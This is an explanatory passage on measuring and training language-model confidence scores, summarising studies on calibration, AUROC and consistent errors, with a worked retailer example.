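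Without new labels, combining token probabilities with the text check and leaving out the activations ranked locations best. This gave AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77 on the two new forms, compared with 0.64 and 0.74 when the network used every input. A retailer could similarly compare the model's answers with the current returns policy, a check that fine-tuning can't distort because it doesn't depend on the model's weights.

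### Labelled data that lack the relevant errors

A fitted confidence model can learn only from the kinds of error in its training data. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) tested an agent that answers business questions by writing database queries. Some questions had no answer in the database and others were ambiguous, so the agent should have declined or asked for clarification.

Lee first scored the agent's answers with a hand-made rule. During development, most answers received the same score, and isotonic regression mapped all the scores to a constant. Lee therefore replaced the rule with a logistic regression that predicts errors from features such as the query's length and the number of tables it joins.

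On the final test, 13 of the agent's 37 answers were wrong. The fitted model had an AURC of 0.436, compared with 0.164 for the rule it had replaced. Random ordering would give about 0.35 on average, so the fitted model did worse than chance. All 13 errors were answers to questions that the agent shouldn't have answered, but Lee had fitted the model only on answerable questions. It had learned to assign lower confidence to complicated queries, but a query that answers the wrong question can be short and simple.

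The size of the difference means little because it comes from only 37 answers in one small project, but its cause is a plausible risk for any company. If a developer fits a confidence model on topics with consistent records, the fitting data may contain none of the errors that the contradictory records produced.

### Training a model to report its confidence

A developer can also train the language model itself to state better confidence scores. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) did this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They sampled several answers to each training question and measured how often the most common one appeared. They then looked up how accurate the model was at that level of agreement and trained it to state that accuracy as its confidence. If answers with 90% agreement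 were right 60% of the time, the target confidence would be about 0.60.

The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence before and after training on the first three kinds of question together:

| Test questions | AUROC before, after | ECE before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | 0.52, 0.67 | 61%, 4% |
| School maths | 0.53, 0.77 | 75%, 6% |
| Trivia | 0.75, 0.86 | 42%, 8% |
| Common misconceptions (new) | 0.67, 0.73 | 10%, 18% |
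| Medicine (new) | 0.71, 0.75 | 23%, 18% |
| Law (new) | 0.58, 0.63 | 33%, 20% |

Accuracy barely changed, so the higher AUROCs don't come from the model making different errors. The gains were smaller on new subjects, and calibration on common misconceptions got worse.

The improvement also didn't carry over to a different way of asking about confidence. Steyvers and colleagues gave the models pairs of questions and asked which one they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on stated percentages didn't reliably improve these comparisons, and training on comparisons didn't improve the percentages. Training on both tasks improved the percentages further in both models, but it made Llama worse at comparisons than training on comparisons alone did. A company should therefore train and test the model on the same confidence question that it will use in practice.

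In another experiment, GPT-4.1-mini was trained to state the raw agreement between its samples, without converting it to accuracy. AUROC was about the same as with the conversion, but ECE was 27 points higher. The model had learned to rank its answers from agreement alone, and the answer key only set the overall level of its confidence.

### When the model is consistently wrong

Agreement between samples is a poor guide to accuracy when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested whether training on the answer key avoids this problem. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would assign to the right option. A linear probe on the fine-tuned copy of each model produced the prediction. Across models and datasets, the correlation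 between confidence and accuracy was 0.73 after training, compared with 0.04 for the confidence the original models stated in words.

Over all the datasets, the models' trained confidence moved from tracking accuracy to tracking consistency as questions became less similar to the training questions. Consistency here means how strongly a model concentrated its probability on one option. On arithmetic problems close to the training data, one Qwen model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics absent from training, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, and confidence was much too high on questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option.

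Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can tell how consistent its answers to any question are, but has to learn from examples how accurate it is on a given topic. They conclude that consistent errors may not be detectable from inside the model. That may be too pessimistic, because Huang and colleagues used probes to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.8. Yax and colleagues also tested only small models that answered without reasoning first.

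Suppose the retailer's model has learned a coherent falsehood, that the return window is 14 days. It gives 400 answers about shipping, of which 95% are right, and 100 answers about the return window, all wrong. Every answer has a confidence of 0.95. Overall accuracy is 76%, so recalibration lowers every score to 0.76. ECE falls to zero, but AUROC stays at 0.5 because the scores still don't distinguish a wrong return window from a correct delivery date. Training the model's confidence on shipping answers probably wouldn't help either, because its confidence on return questions would follow the consistency of its answers, which is high.

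Labelled answers about the return window would solve the problem. A separate correction for that topic would lower its confidence scores to zero, and a model trained on the labels could learn that it is usually wrong about the topic. But a developer who has these labels also knows the right answer, and would do better to correct the model or put the current policy in the prompt. The labels are most useful for discovering the error.

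If return-window questions make up 1% of the traffic, a random sample of 120 answers has a 30% chance of containing none. Sampling by topic makes more sense, with extra answers from topics where the company's rules have changed or its records disagree.

### Preventing the damage

Contradictions are often easier to fix in the records than in the finished model. The retailer can delete transcripts from before the rule change, correct their answers to 30 days, or add the date to each prompt so that both answers are consistent with their context. There seems to be no direct test of how much this improves the ranking of a fine-tuned language model's answers. Deleting records is also risky, because a developer who keeps the wrong side of a disagreement can end up with data that is consistent but false.

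When people really disagree, the developer can keep the disagreement as a soft label, which gives a probability for each option instead of a single answer. Under cross-entropy, one example with a soft label of 0.7 and 0.3 has the same ideal solution as ten examples with ordinary labels split seven to three. In simulations with simple statistical models, de Vries and Thierens found that accurate soft labels gave better estimates than ordinary ones, especially with few examples. When they added random error only to the soft labels, the ordinary labels did better once there was enough data. Soft labels are the wrong fix for an outdated rule, because they would teach the model to keep giving some probability to "14 days".

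Stopping training earlier may limit both overconfidence and memorisation of wrong labels. But in *Confident in a Confidence Score*, the ranking by average token probability usually improved after the first epoch, so stopping very early can leave the ranking worse than further training would. A developer can measure AUROC on clean held-out questions at several checkpoints, choose the one with the highest AUROC among those with acceptable accuracy, and run the final test on a separate set of questions.
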